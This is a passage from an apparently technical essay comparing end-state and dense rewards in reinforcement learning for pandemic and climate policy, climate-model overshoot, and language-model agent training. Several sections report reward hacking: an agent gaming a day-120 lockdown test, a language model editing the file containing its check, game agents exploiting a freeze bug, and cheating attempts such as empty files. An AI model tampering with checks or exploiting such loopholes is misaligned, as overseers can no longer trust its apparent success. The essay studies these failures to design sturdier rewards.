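In all these studies, the researchers chose which reward formula to call true. In the insulin task, this choice determines whether the same behavior counts as reward hacking. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the roles. An agent that spends more on insulin to keep the patient healthy is therefore hacking the reward in the first study and pursuing the intended goal in the second.

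The same objection applies to the pandemic task. Pan and colleagues' larger agents reduced pressure on hospitals and imposed fewer restrictions on average, which many epidemiologists would welcome. This result counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political cost.

Other reward formulas for lockdowns imply quite different values. One of the pandemic rewards in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats an extra 1% of the population in critical condition, or ten patients in a town of 1,000, as equal to the strictest restrictions. Kompella and colleagues' reward does not penalize those ten patients at all. *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) equates a week of lockdown in an average district with 0.2 infections or 0.1 deaths per million people. One death per million therefore counts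 as much as ten weeks of lockdown, but only as much as two infections per million.

The experiments are more informative about the effect of leaving something the designer cares about out of the reward than about the effect of frequent feedback. The proxy and the true reward both arrive every day, so only their content differs. The agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65 and the agent trained on the proxy scored −29.57, so frequent feedback did not cause the worse result.

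### How an agent could game an end-state test

None of these studies trained an agent on a binary end-state reward, so they can't show whether one would have done better. A designer who forgot to include political cost in a daily reward could just as easily forget it when defining success.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 if the town has no restrictions and at most ten critical patients on day 120. It could earn this reward by never imposing restrictions. In Kompella and colleagues' run without restrictions, everybody caught the virus and infections peaked around day 25, with far more critical patients than beds. By day 120 the epidemic would almost certainly be over and the hospital nearly empty.

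A limit on deaths would rule this out, but the agent could then keep the town in full lockdown until day 116 and lift one stage a day. In the simulator, people who need hospital care are admitted about 11 days after infection on average, so any new wave would arrive after the test. This concern is realistic because infections in the simulated districts of *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning* came back whenever restrictions eased.

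An agent with more freedom can interfere with the test itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model earns 1 if a program accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, but it can also earn the 1 by editing the file that contains the check. Comparing the files is a simple way to detect this, and deducting part of the reward for tampering allowed honest performance to recover. An agent that can only choose a lockdown stage has no files to edit, but it can still exploit a fault in its simulator. Some of Pan and colleagues' video-game agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, where it survived without shooting.

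Designers could make a late reopening less attractive by running the simulation for several weeks after the agent's last decision. They could also hold the test on a random day that the agent doesn't know in advance. The agent's expected reward would then be the share of days on which the town would pass, which is the same objective as an undiscounted daily survival reward.

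## Climate scenarios optimised for an end-of-century target

For decades, climate economists have planned policies to meet end-state targets. Their integrated assessment models usually rely on a numerical solver instead of a learning agent, so the results are evidence about which paths an objective favours, not how easily an agent learns from it. The results are useful because modellers have run the same models with different objectives and compared the paths.

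### Two standard objectives

DICE, a small climate-economy model by the economist William Nordhaus, maximises welfare. In each period, people consume what remains of output after investment, the cost of cutting emissions and climate damage. The objective is a discounted sum over all periods,

W = Σ Lₜ × u(cₜ) × e^(−δt)

where L is population, c is consumption per person, u is the utility it brings and δ is the rate at which future welfare loses weight. In the terms of reinforcement learning, this is the return from a dense reward. Damage in 2050 lowers the reward for 2050, and the formula contains no temperature limit. The best amount of warming is a result of the calculation.

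That result depends heavily on damage estimates and the discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, revised DICE and got a much lower optimal temperature than before. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* uses another set of updates and finds that the welfare-maximising path meets those targets. These revisions greatly changed the recommended public policy without changing the form of the objective.

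Larger models mostly take a target as given and minimise the discounted cost of meeting it. The target may be a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world may emit by 2100. A budget works as a temperature target because warming is nearly proportional to the total emitted. These models typically leave out climate damage and use the target in its place. A hot decade before 2100 therefore adds nothing to the cost they minimise, as long as the world meets the target in the end.

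Modellers can also combine the two approaches. Energi og Klima's *Have we discounted our future?* lists several of Nordhaus's runs of DICE, including one that maximises welfare without a temperature limit and one that maximises it while keeping warming below 2.5°C.

### Why the cheapest path exceeds the limit

In an invented example, the world sets its emissions in 2020 and again in 2060, each time for the next 40 years. Without measures to cut emissions, it would emit 10 units in each period. The budget through 2100 is 6 units, so the world must avoid 14 units in total. Avoiding *a* units in one period costs *a*². The same formula applies beyond 10 units, where the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits.

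Without discounting, the cheapest plan avoids 7 units in each half, at a cost of 49 + 49 = 98. The world then emits 3 units in each half and never exceeds the budget.

At a discount rate of 5%, a cost 40 years later counts for 1/1.05⁴⁰, or about a seventh. Moving one unit of effort from the first half to the second saves 49 − 36 = 13 in the first half and adds 64 − 49 = 15 in the second, which is only 2.1 after discounting. Moving more effort keeps lowering the total discounted cost until the marginal cost of effort is seven times as high in the second half as in the first. At that point, the world avoids 1.74 units in the first half and 12.26 in the second. It has emitted 8.26 units by 2060, 38% more than the budget, and then removes 2.26.

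| When the budget applies | Discount rate | Emissions 2020–2060 | Emissions 2060–2100 | Discounted cost | Undiscounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2100 | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 98 | 98 |
| In 2100 | 2% | 5.64 | 0.36 | 61 | 112 |
| In 2100 | 5% | 8.26 | −2.26 | 24 | 153 |
| In 2100, but net removal is impossible | 5% | 6.00 | 0 | 30 | 116 |
| Throughout | 5% | 6.00 | 0 | 30 | 116 |

In this example, the overshoot disappears if the discount rate falls to 2%, if the world can't remove more than it emits, or if the budget applies throughout the period. At a 5% discount rate, the overshoot path has the lowest discounted cost of the three paths in the table but the highest undiscounted cost.

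The same reasoning, applied to a choice every year, leads to a carbon price that rises at the discount rate. This is the Hotelling rule, which economists first derived for exhaustible resources such as oil. At 5%, the price grows about fiftyfold in 80 years. It starts too low to cause deep emissions cuts and ends high enough to pay for carbon removal on a huge scale.

### How much the discount rate matters

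*The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in WITCH, a detailed model with 13 world regions. The study tested eight discount rates from 1% to 8%, seven carbon budgets and three assumptions about removal technology. The figures below are for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2100, with two removal technologies available: power stations that burn plant matter and capture the carbon dioxide, and machines that take it directly from the air.

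| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions | 2072 | 2079 |

Net zero comes later at the lower rate because emissions fall more in the early decades and so don't need to go as far below zero afterwards.

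The discount rate's effect on overshoot depends on carbon removal, as in the two-period example. Each percentage point added to the discount rate raised the overshoot by 11.7 percentage points when both technologies were available, by 5.7 with the power plants alone and by 1.6 with neither.

The discount rate also determined how costs were divided between generations. At 5%, climate measures cost the generation of 2080–2110 about four times as much, relative to output, as the generation of 2020–2050. At 2–3%, the costs relative to output were about equal. Emmerling and colleagues recommend rates in this range instead of the usual 5–6%, partly for consistency. Very strict climate targets maximise welfare only at low discount rates, so it makes little sense to adopt such a target and then use a high rate to plan how to reach it. The usual rates have an advantage if a model should also predict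 how companies invest, because they are in line with market interest rates.

When designers of learning agents borrow these rates, the right discount factor depends on whether the reward is utility or dollars. In WITCH, the discount rate for money is δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With the model's default values and average growth, this is 1% + 1.5 × 1.6% = 3.4%. If the reward is utility, the utility function already accounts for people getting richer, so only the 1% belongs in the discount factor, which is then about 0.99 per year. If the reward is a cost in dollars, the full 3.4% applies and the factor is about 0.967. Over 80 years, a reward keeps 45% of its weight with the first factor and 7% with the second.

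### Fixing the peak instead of the end

Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues (2019), in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, point out a contradiction in many published scenarios: the best way to keep warming to a given level appears to be to exceed it first. They trace this to the focus on 2100 in combination with discounting. Their alternative has three parts, which modellers set separately:

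1. When warming peaks. Modellers set the year in which net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, for example 2050, 2060 or 2070.
2. How high the peak is. Modellers limit total emissions up to that year.
3. What happens afterwards. Modellers set the amount of net removal per year, from zero, which keeps the temperature roughly stable, to about 11 billion tonnes, which slowly lowers it.

Peak warming then no longer depends on how much carbon dioxide later generations remove. The discount rate has little influence on the main climate results, though it can still affect how the world divides the effort before the peak.

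This design requires modellers to make choices they used to leave to the solver. In *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020) object that a model with all three settings fixed in advance doesn't find the cheapest path to a given temperature. Rogelj and colleagues see making the choices explicit as an advantage, because the choices concern fairness between generations. With an end-of-century target, the discount rate determines these choices, and few readers of a scenario would look for them there.

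### Same final temperature, different paths

Johansson and colleagues still used the solver to find the path, but changed the target. They used GET-Climate, a model of the energy system, and a revised version of DICE with climate damage switched off. They first set a limit, from 2100 onwards, on radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap. They then repeated each run, using the temperature it had reached in 2100 as a ceiling for the whole century. The table shows the GET-Climate results for 2020–2100, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

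| Warming in 2100 | Net removal, target in 2100 | Net removal, ceiling | All removal, target in 2100 | All removal, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6°C | 400 | 170 | 1,010 | 980 |
| 1.8°C | 240 | 80 | 810 | 800 |
| 2.3°C | 50 | 10 | 530 | 490 |

Net removal is the amount by which removal exceeds emissions in the same year. The ceiling cut net removal by more than half but hardly changed total removal, so the world would still have to build removal plants. Under the ceiling, the world cut emissions faster at first and later used more of its removal to offset emissions that were expensive to avoid.

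For the strictest target, the ceiling raised the discounted cost from 1.54% to 1.64% of discounted output in GET-Climate and from 2.11% to 2.83% in the revised DICE. These figures exclude the damage that the ceiling prevents.

This experiment changed the measured quantity as well as the timing, and a forcing target has its own loophole. The forcing from a tonne of carbon dioxide falls to about 40% of its initial value after a century, but most of the warming remains. Cancelling a tonne emitted today would therefore require removing about 0.4 tonnes in 2100 under the forcing target, but about one tonne under a temperature target. As a proxy for warming, forcing understates how much late removal is needed. Johansson and colleagues judge this effect to be much smaller than that of discounting.

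A larger comparison by nine modelling teams, published in 2021, avoided this complication because both of its targets were carbon budgets. One budget covered the whole century, so the world could exceed it temporarily and remove the excess from the atmosphere by 2100. The other covered only the years until net-zero emissions, which ruled out a temporary excess. With a budget of 500 billion tonnes, allowing a temporary excess delayed net zero by 5 to 15 years and made peak warming 0.08–0.16°C higher.

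In the comparison, avoiding overshoot lowered near-term economic output by 0.5–4.8% for a 1.5°C limit and by 0.1% to about 1.6% for a 2°C limit. By 2100, however, output was higher in every model on the paths that limited overshoot, by about 1.2% on average for these targets. Most of these paths were cheaper over the whole century if the discount rate was below about 2%. The two-period example has a similar threshold, at about 3.4%. The teams did not count the benefits of less climate damage, which makes overshoot look better than it would if they were included.

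Overshoot does make some targets reachable. If strong measures began in 2020, the smallest whole-century budget that any of the models could meet was 200 billion tonnes with overshoot and 400 billion tonnes without it.

### What can go wrong after the peak

All these paths assume that removal will work as planned. If net removal turns out to be impossible after 2060 in the two-period example, the overshoot path can't get below 8.26 units, while the path that kept to the budget throughout is still at 6.

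According to the Grantham Institute's *Overconfidence in overshoot* (2023), there is a one-in-six chance that the world warms by more than another 0.2°C after carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. Reversing such a rise would be slow. In the climate model that Rogelj and colleagues used, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.46°C of warming. At that rate, cooling the world by 0.1°C would take about 22 years of removing 10 billion tonnes a year.

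*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) finds that even after temperatures come back down from an overshoot, the climate and its risks differ, globally and regionally, from those in a world that avoided it. It also finds that lowering temperatures again can reduce long-term risks compared with letting them settle at the peak, so carbon removal is still worth having after an overshoot. But a final test that covers only the temperature in 2100 would give the same result for a world that overshot and returned as for one that never overshot.

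The newest scenarios deal with this partly by describing the path. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents seven scenarios for the next round of international climate simulations. Two, Very Low and Low-to-Negative, aim for 1.5°C at the end of the century but differ in how far they exceed it before then. A third, Low, is designed so that warming is likely to stay below 2°C at all times.

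Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the published emissions through a simple climate model. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C and falls to 1.6°C in 2100, while in Low-to-Negative it is 1.7°C in 2100. But by 2150 the world removes 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in Very Low and 2,360 billion in Low-to-Negative. About 1,750 billion tonnes of the Low-to-Negative total is stored underground, which exceeds one estimate of the prudent limit, 1,460 billion tonnes (range 1,290 to 2,710 billion).

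A strict 1.5°C ceiling is no longer a practical alternative, because it would rule out almost every path. Even the Very Low scenario has about a 90% chance of exceeding it. The scenario team instead asked for an overshoot "as low as plausible", which leaves the modellers to judge what is plausible.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also told the modellers to leave climate damage out of the scenarios, because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate damage and would otherwise count it twice. This is a good reason to omit damage from a scenario, but a reward designed the same way would not penalise the years of overshoot.

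### What carries over to learning agents

The overshoot paths were optimal under the solvers' objective, so an agent that learned well from the same objective would choose them too. A better learning algorithm would make overshoot more likely.

Discounting favours overshoot only under some rewards, however. If the agent's only reward comes in 2100, overshoot earns the same return as any other successful path. If the reward also subtracts the cost of the agent's measures each year, overshoot has an advantage because it delays those costs, and discounting reduces their weight. GCAM-Gym's reward does not have this weakness, because it penalises warming above 1.5°C in every period and its return is undiscounted.

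The exploration problem doesn't arise in the same form for GET-Climate's solver, because it plans with perfect foresight. It can calculate from the equations how a tonne emitted in 2020 affects the climate in 2100, and it converts the final target into a carbon price for every year. A learning agent with the same target would have to estimate these effects from trial runs. The scenarios therefore can't show whether an agent would find the overshoot path, a more cautious one or no successful path.

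Impossible targets are also easier to detect with a solver than with a reinforcement learning agent. In 4 of Emmerling and colleagues' 168 runs, the solver reported that no path met the conditions. An agent given an impossible end-state target would keep receiving zero reward, and its designers couldn't easily tell whether the target was impossible or the agent had not reached it yet.

Learning agents could have an advantage where the future is uncertain. A solver with perfect foresight can rely on carbon removal in 2080 because, in its model, removal always works. An agent trained in a simulator where removal sometimes fails could learn to cut emissions earlier as a precaution. How much it cut early would depend on how heavily the reward penalised a missed target.

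## End-state and step-by-step rewards in training language-model agents

The comparison of rewards in the AYS model is open to doubt because Wolf tuned the agents for only one of the three rewards. Researchers have run similar but better-controlled comparisons with language-model agents, which work through long tasks, such as repairing a company's database, by issuing commands and reading the results. At the end, a program checks the work. Designers can reward the agent only for passing that check, or they can also give it credit for progress. Several recent studies changed the reward while keeping the starting model, the tasks and the amount of training the same.

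*FLARE* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in agents that write software. One version earned a reward only if the finished program passed its tests, while the other also earned scores from a model that scored its individual steps. The second version did better on all four benchmarks. However, the method combined the step scores into a single figure for the whole attempt, so the reward did not distinguish between steps. The gain therefore came from grading whole attempts more finely rather than from rewarding the agent earlier.

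### Why a batch of failures teaches nothing

Many of these studies use group-based training, in which the agent learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. The best-known version is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, say eight. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Each attempt receives a total reward R.
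3. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates an advantage, (R − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes everything the agent did in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and everything it did in the others less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts passes and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

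If an agent passes each attempt with probability p, all n attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of eight, Hu and colleagues calculate that this happens 66% of the time when p is 5%, and 92% of the time when p is 1%. Doubling the group to 16 attempts only lowers the first figure to 44%. Researchers can discard these groups and draw new ones, but on hard tasks this wastes most of the computing. PPO, which compares each attempt with a learned prediction instead of with other attempts, has a milder version of the same problem.

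Credit for progress makes failed attempts comparable. If four attempts all fail but complete 5%, 26%, 69% and 90% of the task, their advantages are −1.26, −0.64, 0.64 and 1.26. The weight given to progress doesn't affect these values, because it scales the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. Even a small weight therefore makes the progress score the entire objective in a group without a success. This is dangerous if the score measures the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu Wang in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed because the extra reward was not aligned with the task.

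### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* compared four rewards on a travel-planning task. The agent receives a request, looks up transport, accommodation and other details with six search tools, and writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against common-sense rules, such as not inventing facts, and rules set by the traveller, such as a budget. The itinerary succeeds only if it meets every rule, much like an end-state test with limits on carbon, output and inequality.

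The rewards were:

- **Dense:** the share of rules the plan meets in each set, plus bonuses for meeting a whole set and for full success.
- **Semi-sparse:** only the bonuses.
- **Success only:** 1 for a plan that meets every rule, otherwise 0.
- **Dense to sparse:** the dense reward at first, changing to the success-only reward during training.

All four arrive when the plan is finished, so the study tested how fine the reward should be, not when it should come.

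The researchers trained models of three sizes, measured by number of parameters. Each model had first learned to imitate 1,198 successful examples. The table shows how often the models succeeded on 1,000 new requests.

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success only | Dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
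| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

The study concludes that smaller models benefit from a staged reward, that the largest learns best from the dense one, and that no model does best with success-only rewards. The differences are small, so I would state these conclusions more cautiously.

The success-only reward was never more than 3.3 points behind the best, and with 1,000 test requests, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between two equally good models. The only gap clearly larger than that was between the dense and dense-to-sparse rewards for the largest model.

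The starting success rates help explain why the success-only reward did so well. If all requests were equally hard, about 56%, 35% and 17% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes at the start of training for the three model sizes. That share falls to about 4% once a model succeeds a third of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true shares would be higher, but most models soon had successes to learn from.

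Other training choices mattered more than the reward. With the semi-sparse reward, two algorithms that explore more widely raised the smallest model's success rate from 30.1% to about 37%, but neither helped the larger models. The mix of training tasks had a bigger effect. With the dense-to-sparse reward, the mid-sized model reached 49.9% when trained on easy, medium and hard requests, compared with 25.9% when trained only on hard ones.

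The researchers also tested the models on an unfamiliar task, answering factual questions with a search engine. The largest model got 41.9% right before reinforcement learning and 36.7% after training with the dense reward, a drop the researchers attribute to overly dense rewards. But density can't be the whole explanation, because the success-only reward also lowered the score, to 38.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

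### When all 192 attempts fail

Hu and colleagues worked on longer tasks, where failure is normal. For their TEV project, they built 1,170 practice tasks backwards from known answers. In one task, a program generates a complete and correct set of shop records and then damages the files in known ways, and the agent has to rebuild the database. Because the program has the correct result for each intermediate stage, it can score the agent's work after every turn. A later stage earns credit only to the extent that the stages it depends on are correct. They also tried 14 ways of cheating, such as handing in empty files, and rejected any task in which any of these earned credit.

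To see what a pass-or-fail reward would miss, they ran 12 versions of the database task. An untrained model and a trained one each made eight attempts at every version, and none of the 192 attempts passed. A reward only for passing would have given the agent nothing to learn from in any of the 24 groups of eight attempts. The progress scores ranged from 0.05 to 1 and differed within every group. In one attempt, the agent rebuilt the database completely but never submitted it.

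The researchers used these attempts to check the reward, not to train a model. In a separate experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different rewards and tested it on 18 tasks from an outside benchmark, with five attempts at each.

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
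| Passing, plus the level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
| Passing, plus the change in progress at every turn | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

Rewarding the model only for passing did not improve its performance. It also took almost twice as much computing per training step as rewarding changes in progress, probably because the algorithm had to replace many failed groups. The progress rewards raised the average score, but the model solved only one more task.

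The third row of the table shows that agents rewarded for their level of progress made longer attempts and more often ran out of room before submitting their work. They kept collecting reward for a nearly finished task, much as agents in the AYS model collected the distance reward for staying near the green end point.

### Long household tasks and shorter robot tasks

In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to control simulated robots from images. In household tasks, which could take more than 20 steps, the model gave general commands such as "find a hand towel". In shorter tasks, it controlled a robot arm directly. The researchers added two rewards to the one for success. The agent received the first once for each subgoal it reached. The second encouraged good behaviour, for example by penalizing commands that the robot could not carry out.

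On types of household task that the model had not practised, the two additions together raised the success rate from 46% to 60%. On the arm tasks they added only 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards matter most for long tasks. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in their subgoals. A household task could have several, while an arm task had only one, which was to bring the gripper close to the right object. The smaller gain on the arm tasks may partly reflect a less informative reward.

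Training on success alone raised the model's success rate on unfamiliar arm tasks from 32% to about 42%, but brought no improvement on unfamiliar household tasks. A lack of starting skill does not explain the difference, because the model already solved 47% of the household tasks before reinforcement learning. The likelier obstacle was working out which of many steps had caused each success. In support of this explanation, success on the household tasks rose by 12 points when the researchers made PPO estimate one value for each turn instead of one for each fragment of text.

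Reinforcement learning did not work without some initial skill. A model that had seen no examples beforehand scored 0 on every task after training.

### Less blame for the steps that worked

*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated robot on ten long tasks, each a series of subtasks. If the robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, a reward based only on final success discourages all four. AtomicRL reduces how much a failed subtask counts against the completed ones. It relies on a separate model to recognize when each subtask ends.

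The researchers combined this method and ordinary PPO with different rewards, starting from a deliberately weak model. The table shows the success rates.

| Reward in addition to success | Ordinary PPO | With reduced blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| For each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| For continuous progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| For continuous progress, faded out during training | – | 89.6% |

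With ordinary PPO, each denser reward did better. With reduced blame, the densest reward did slightly worse than the subtask reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that progress rewards guide a weak agent but later distract it from finishing the task, so they gradually reduced the weight of the progress reward. They may be right, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The robot attempted each of the ten tasks 50 times. Over 500 attempts, the densest reward produced two fewer successes than the subtask reward, and the fading reward produced one more.

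Reducing the blame added 9.6 points without any extra reward, while the densest reward added 3.6 points to ordinary PPO. However, the method still requires the start and end of each subtask to be identified, so information about progress enters through the algorithm instead of the reward.

### Does progress credit help early and mislead later?

The early benefit is clearest where success is very rare, as in the TEV experiments. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) likewise found that success-only rewards brought no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems, while credit for correctly completed segments led to improvement. In the travel-planning study, where even the smallest model started with a success rate of 7%, the dense and success-only rewards gave similar results.

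The initial success rate is therefore a better guide than model size, but it is not enough on its own. In ERA, progress credit helped most on the tasks where the model already succeeded more often. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained two models of similar size to put shuffled parts of a document back in order. When only a perfect order earned a reward, one model did about as well as it had with partial credit, while the other did much worse.

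There is less evidence that progress credit misleads agents later, and whether it does depends largely on how designers calculate it. Fu and colleagues warn that simple rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead to worse policies. The TEV agents rewarded for their level of progress are one example of a badly designed incentive. But fading out the credit on a schedule does not always help. In the travel-planning study, fading beat the dense reward by 1.8 points for the smallest model and 2.9 points for the middle one, gains that could be due to chance, but did 5.8 points worse for the largest model.

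TEV's reward becomes less misleading without a schedule. Because it gives up the guarantee of the shaping theorem, it can favour an agent that succeeds less often, but only if the two success rates are close. The gap must be smaller than

0.2 × (1 − p)

where p is the lower of the two rates. This limit is 20 percentage points if the less successful agent never passes, 10 if it passes half the time and 2 if it passes 90% of the time. The possible distortion therefore shrinks as the agents improve, whereas a fixed schedule removes guidance whether or not an agent still needs it.

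### Where public policy differs

Language-model agents start with a great deal of knowledge, and most of those in these studies had also learned from successful examples. Agents in policy simulators usually start with neither, so success-only rewards may not work as well for them as they did in travel planning. Designers can check this before training by running a few hundred random episodes and counting how many succeed.

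Progress is also harder to define for a public policy. TEV could measure it exactly because a program had created the right answer first. Hu and colleagues accepted only tasks with answers known in this way and excluded open-ended tasks that ask the agent to improve something. Most public policy tasks are open-ended in this sense. Other methods need a reference solution. Fu and colleagues use one for each problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, train agents to operate phone apps and give positive credit only for the steps before the first mistake, which they find by comparing the agent's actions with an expert's. There is no expert record of 35 years of successful carbon pricing. A path from a conventional solver could take its place, but the agent would then earn credit for resembling the solver.

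In the travel-planning study, everyone agreed that a successful plan had to meet all the rules, and partial credit was only a means of getting there. This reward looks easier to copy, because designers could count how many limits a final state meets. But if a government can't meet all its limits at once, which one the agent gives up depends on the credit for each.

Early progress can also be misleading when it causes later failure. Correct early work in a database task usually makes later stages easier, but in Strnad and colleagues' larger model, decades of seemingly harmless inaction led to failure much later. If designers treated those decades as a completed subtask, AtomicRL's method would remove much of the penalty that the inaction should receive for the later failure.

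Finally, these agents can retry their tasks many times. Hu and colleagues used 192 attempts for each training step, eight times the largest budget for an entire search in GCAM-Gym. Small models such as AYS allow far more attempts, but success in a simulator still has to carry over to the real world. Zhang and colleagues tested this with robots and found a correlation of 0.91 between success in simulation and success on a real robot, across nine combinations of task and training method. A real robot trained with AtomicRL in simulation had an average success rate of 69% on three tasks, compared with 48% for one that had only imitated examples. A government can't run such a test on a carbon price path, because it gets one attempt and the result takes decades to appear.

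## How designers choose rewards, and who is accountable

Most designers write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. It is usually obvious when an agent has gone wrong in a game, but in a policy simulator, a designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the carbon price looks sensible has partly chosen the price path by hand.

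### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works with one algorithm also works with others. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it consists of four numbers, one for each combination.

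The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. When they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first. The rank correlation was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning speed. With one reward, agents were fed for about 12,600 of 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, but for about 94,300 at 0.8.

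Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents with four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards. The reward rankings for PPO and A2C were weakly correlated, at 0.25, and no other pair exceeded 0.13. Each ranking rests on ten runs per reward, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement. The count also covers all of training, so it reflects learning speed more than final performance. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was simply 1 for each step fed and 0 otherwise.

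A comparison of rewards using a single algorithm, or using settings tuned for one of the rewards, as in Wolf's thesis, may therefore be weak evidence of how those rewards would affect other agents.

### Scoring states instead of paths

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could for this task. The plain reward would have worked with every algorithm on offer, but 97% of the experts added intermediate rewards. Only 47% ended with a reward that made the intended behaviour optimal wherever the food and water were. Of 22 experts who had tried several rewards and chosen one that was correct in at least the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

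Experts wrote incorrect rewards mainly because they scored how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up the scores. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these numbers, the agent earns the most reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

The same mistake is easy to make with public policy. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each year with a clean, growing economy, 0.3 for a stagnant fossil economy and −1 for a recession. If the switch to clean energy takes 20 years of recession, a 35-year episode that makes the switch returns −20 + 15 = −5. Staying with the fossil economy returns 35 × 0.3 = 10.5, so the agent learns to stay, even though the designer scored the clean economy highest.

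### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether published rewards have such faults. They reviewed 19 papers that train agents to drive and examined ten of them closely, often by writing to the researchers. They developed eight checks:

- Does the reward include shaping without a guarantee that it is safe?
- Does it rank two outcomes differently from how people would?
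- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Does it contain a loophole that agents learn to use?
- Does it leave out something that matters?
- Does it count the same thing twice?
- Did the designers tune it by trial and error?
- Have they failed to publish the full problem, including the discount factor and what ends an episode?

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the centre of its lane. The researchers examined ten papers closely, including eight of these 13, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the real objective.

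The ranking check compares the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. The risk check measures how often a car can crash before staying parked scores better than driving. Suppose arriving earns 100 points, crashing halfway earns −10 and staying parked earns 0. This reward correctly ranks parking above crashing, but a car that crashes on 90% of its trips averages 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so driving still beats parking. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would beat parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

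One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. Designers also have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because an agent that cannot yet drive may learn never to move if the penalty is high. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the correct penalty first, then training with a smaller one that gradually rises to it.

All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers stated the full problem, so Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details for the other nine from the researchers.

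Designers of policy agents can apply the same checks by scoring three paths by hand: doing nothing, a disaster and a success. This would have revealed a possible problem with GCAM-Gym's reward, which gives never charging for carbon a higher score than some paths that meet the 2°C target.

### Help from comparisons and language models

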